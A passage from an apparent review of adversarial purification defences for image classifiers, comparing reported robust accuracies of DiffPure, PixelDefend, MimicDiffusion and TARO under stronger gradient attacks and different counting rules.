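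Lee and Kim found similar gaps for other purifiers at the same budget. ADP is a score-based purifier that uses Langevin dynamics, GDMP is a diffusion purifier that guides denoising with the input, and DISCO uses a different kind of network. The right-hand column gives the lowest accuracy under the direct or surrogate gradients.

| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under stronger gradients |
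|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA had broken PixelDefend, but here it was the weaker attack by 33 to 52 points. Its identity function ignores everything the purifier does to the image, which seems to weaken the attack more when a purifier adds noise and rebuilds the picture than when it shifts each value within a narrow range. A purifier that withstands BPDA may therefore still fail against a stronger attack. This also weakens the Hilbert results, which rely on a short attack of the same type as BPDA.

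Two other studies found nearly the same accuracy for DiffPure using different attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) backpropagates through the purification one segment at a time to save memory, and adds a loss that makes the intermediate images deviate from their usual path. It lowered DiffPure's two original accuracies to 46.88% and 45.31%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, reports 45.83% under its own full-gradient attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the original 70.64% as an overestimate.

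### One purification or many

Because DiffPure is random, an attacked image can fool the classifier after some purifications and not after others, which makes it unclear whether the attack has succeeded. This ambiguity does not arise with PixelDefend, which is deterministic.

The measured robustness of a randomized purifier can depend on how repeated runs are counted. Suppose each purification of an attacked image independently leads to an error with probability 0.2. A test that purifies the image once counts it as correct 80% of the time. If an attacker can submit the image ten times and needs only one error, the defence holds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the defender instead purifies it ten times and takes a majority vote, the vote fails at most 3.3% of the time, even counting ties as failures.

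Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that a single evaluation understates the risk from repeated submissions. They also argued that averaging gradients over all random purifications can misdirect an attack, and designed one that focuses on the vulnerable purifications.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, accepted the point about repeated submissions but traced much of the remaining robustness to faulty gradient code. In one case, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. They wrote code that computes exact gradients and used it to attack DiffPure again. With the usual single purification, 10 attack steps reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study.

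A further test used up to 100 steps and a stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications at any step led to an error. Accuracy fell to 17.19% under this rule, compared with 39.45% when the prediction was decided by a majority vote of ten purifications.

| Tested by | Attack on DiffPure, budget 8/255 | Purifications used to judge success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
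| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One | 70.64% and 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate gradients | One | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | Segment-wise gradients, added loss | One | 46.88% and 45.31% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, 10 steps | One | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, up to 100 steps | Any of ten wrong | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, up to 100 steps | Majority of ten | 39.45% |

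The three later groups used different attacks, but their results for a single purification lie within about three points of each other, and all are more than 20 points below the original figures. The fall from 48% to 17% reflects both a longer search and stricter counting, so it does not measure the effect of better gradients alone. More chances to err do not fully explain the fall either, because the noise alone caused few additional failures on clean images, where accuracy was 89.06% when a single error in ten tries counted as a failure and 91.02% under majority vote.

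The relevant row depends on the service. The strict rule fits a spam filter that keeps no record of past submissions, because an attacker can try the same image as often as needed. An operator who can run ten purifications per image could use a vote, which is slower but leaves more than twice as many images correctly labelled.

The two groups still disagree about whether purifiers need specially designed attacks. Kassis and colleagues list Wang and colleagues' measurements of robust accuracy under the strict rule as 36.91% against an ordinary full-gradient attack and 22.66% against DiffHammer. When Kassis and colleagues reran DiffHammer with their own gradients, they got 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the ordinary attack. They attribute small differences like this to random variation.

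That explanation is not fully convincing for DiffPure. Of the 256 images tested, 26 survived DiffHammer and 44 survived the ordinary attack, a gap of a little over two standard errors even if we treat the results as coming from separate samples. On GDMP, however, DiffHammer did slightly worse under the strict rule and clearly worse under majority vote, 25.39% against 16.8%. Correct gradients seem to matter more than a special attack, but the evidence does not show that special attacks are useless.

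Kassis and colleagues also offer a proof that an end-to-end attack steers the diffusion model towards adversarial outputs. This undermines the assumption that a purifier necessarily returns natural images, because the denoiser is a neural network that an attacker can manipulate through its input. The proof establishes what the attack optimises, but not how often a search within 8 colour levels succeeds, which has to be judged from the measured accuracies.

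### Rules for testing defences that work at test time

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined a range of defences that run an optimisation while processing an input. None clearly improved on a static classifier, which computes its answer in a fixed way. Some made the underlying classifier less robust while increasing the computation needed to run it.

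Lee and Kim's tests of SODEF, another defence, show how an evaluation can hide such damage. The classifier alone scored 53.69%. Adding SODEF seemed to raise the score to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but with full gradients the defended system scored only 49.28%. A fair test therefore has to include the unprotected classifier and attack both systems as strongly as possible. Athalye and colleagues made this comparison for PixelDefend and reported that it added nothing to an adversarially trained network.

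Lee and Kim recommend testing diffusion purifiers with PGD and averaged gradients rather than AutoAttack, and backpropagating directly through the whole defence. If there isn't enough memory for that, they recommend a surrogate process rather than the adjoint method. This advice does not transfer directly to PixelDefend, because greedy decoding has no useful derivative. BPDA or a gradient-free search remains the natural choice for attacking PixelDefend, and BPDA might do more damage with a better-designed substitute for the defence in the backward pass than it did with the identity function.

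RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers that started in 2020, deals with the problem by restricting entries to classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, give deterministic outputs and run no optimisation loop at test time. PixelDefend breaks the gradient rule but satisfies the determinism rule, which DiffPure breaks. PixelDefend's greedy loop is an approximate optimisation over 3,072 values, so it also conflicts with the purpose of the third rule, though perhaps not its wording. The gradient-based version that Uesato and colleagues attacked plainly breaks that rule.

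RobustBench ranks classifiers mainly by AutoAttack, and its rules exclude systems for which a standard attack may give a misleadingly high score, so these exclusions do not mean that a defence is weak. The difference between 70.64% and about 46% for DiffPure is an example of this kind of error.

### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

Tests of newer purifiers have repeated some old problems. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Its developers reported robust accuracies of 92.67% and 92.26% on CIFAR-10 with two classifiers. Kassis and colleagues point out that the guidance is itself a gradient, so an attack must differentiate that gradient to trace the input's effect, which standard software does not do by default. The attack used in the original test therefore lacked a meaningful gradient, much like Song and colleagues' attack on the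 unrolled PixelCNN.

With the missing path restored, MimicDiffusion scored 2.73% and 4.3% at a budget of 8/255 when one failure among 128 purifications was enough to count as a failure. Under majority vote, it scored 25.78% and 27.73%, lower than DiffPure.

Kassis and colleagues also attacked diffusion purifiers with low-frequency changes, which alter neighbouring pixels together. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, producing fine patterns that the purifier's noise easily masks. Their attack passes the image through a chain of filters that smooth each pixel with its neighbours, and adjusts the filter weights to make the classifier err. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

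This attack is limited by LPIPS, a measure of perceived similarity, instead of an L∞ budget. Its threshold is one that earlier work associates with imperceptible changes. The attack may change a colour value by more than 8 levels, so the 3% does not replace the 39.45% measured at 8/255. The result is still serious for an operator, since attackers care whether people notice a change and have no reason to stay within a numerical budget. Nobody seems to have tried the attack on a PixelCNN purifier. Smooth changes would probably work well against one, because PixelCNNs tend to rate smooth images as probable.

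Some recent purifiers again search explicitly for a probable image. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. The purifier takes gradient steps that raise a lower bound on the image's log-probability and, like PixelDefend, clips the total change to a fixed limit. Unlike PixelDefend, the method trains the classifier together with the autoencoder, so that images with good reconstructions should also get the right label.

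Yang and colleagues list PixelDefend among the purifiers that BPDA defeated, and claim that their own purifier withstands it. They also describe an attack that combines the classifier's loss with the likelihood bound. In Lee and Kim's tests, other purifiers looked much more robust under BPDA than they were, so the BPDA result is limited evidence that Yang and colleagues' purifier is robust.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, start from a similar search problem. They look for the image that minimises

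L_fid(x, x_adv) + λR(x),

where the first term penalises distance from the input x_adv, R penalises improbable images and λ sets the balance. PixelDefend's objective is a special case in which the penalty is zero within the defence budget and infinite outside it. TARO estimates the direction of improvement with a diffusion model at two or three noise levels. With two levels, it moves the image towards

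u_c + γ(u_f − u_c),

where u_c is the denoised image after heavy noise and u_f the one after light noise. Heavy noise suppresses more of the attack but blurs the picture, while light noise preserves detail along with more of the attack. The weight γ sets how much detail to restore, and can exceed 1.

Wesego and Rooshenas report that TARO is more robust than earlier diffusion purifiers under L∞ attacks and keeps high accuracy on clean images. It has more difficulty with L2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change instead of the change to each colour value. The researchers attacked the whole system, averaging over the noise and keeping the derivatives through the optimisation loop, and found that omitting those derivatives can greatly inflate the measured accuracy. These tests are much stronger than those PixelDefend faced in 2017, but TARO's developers ran them themselves, as DiffPure's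 developers did for its 70.64% result.
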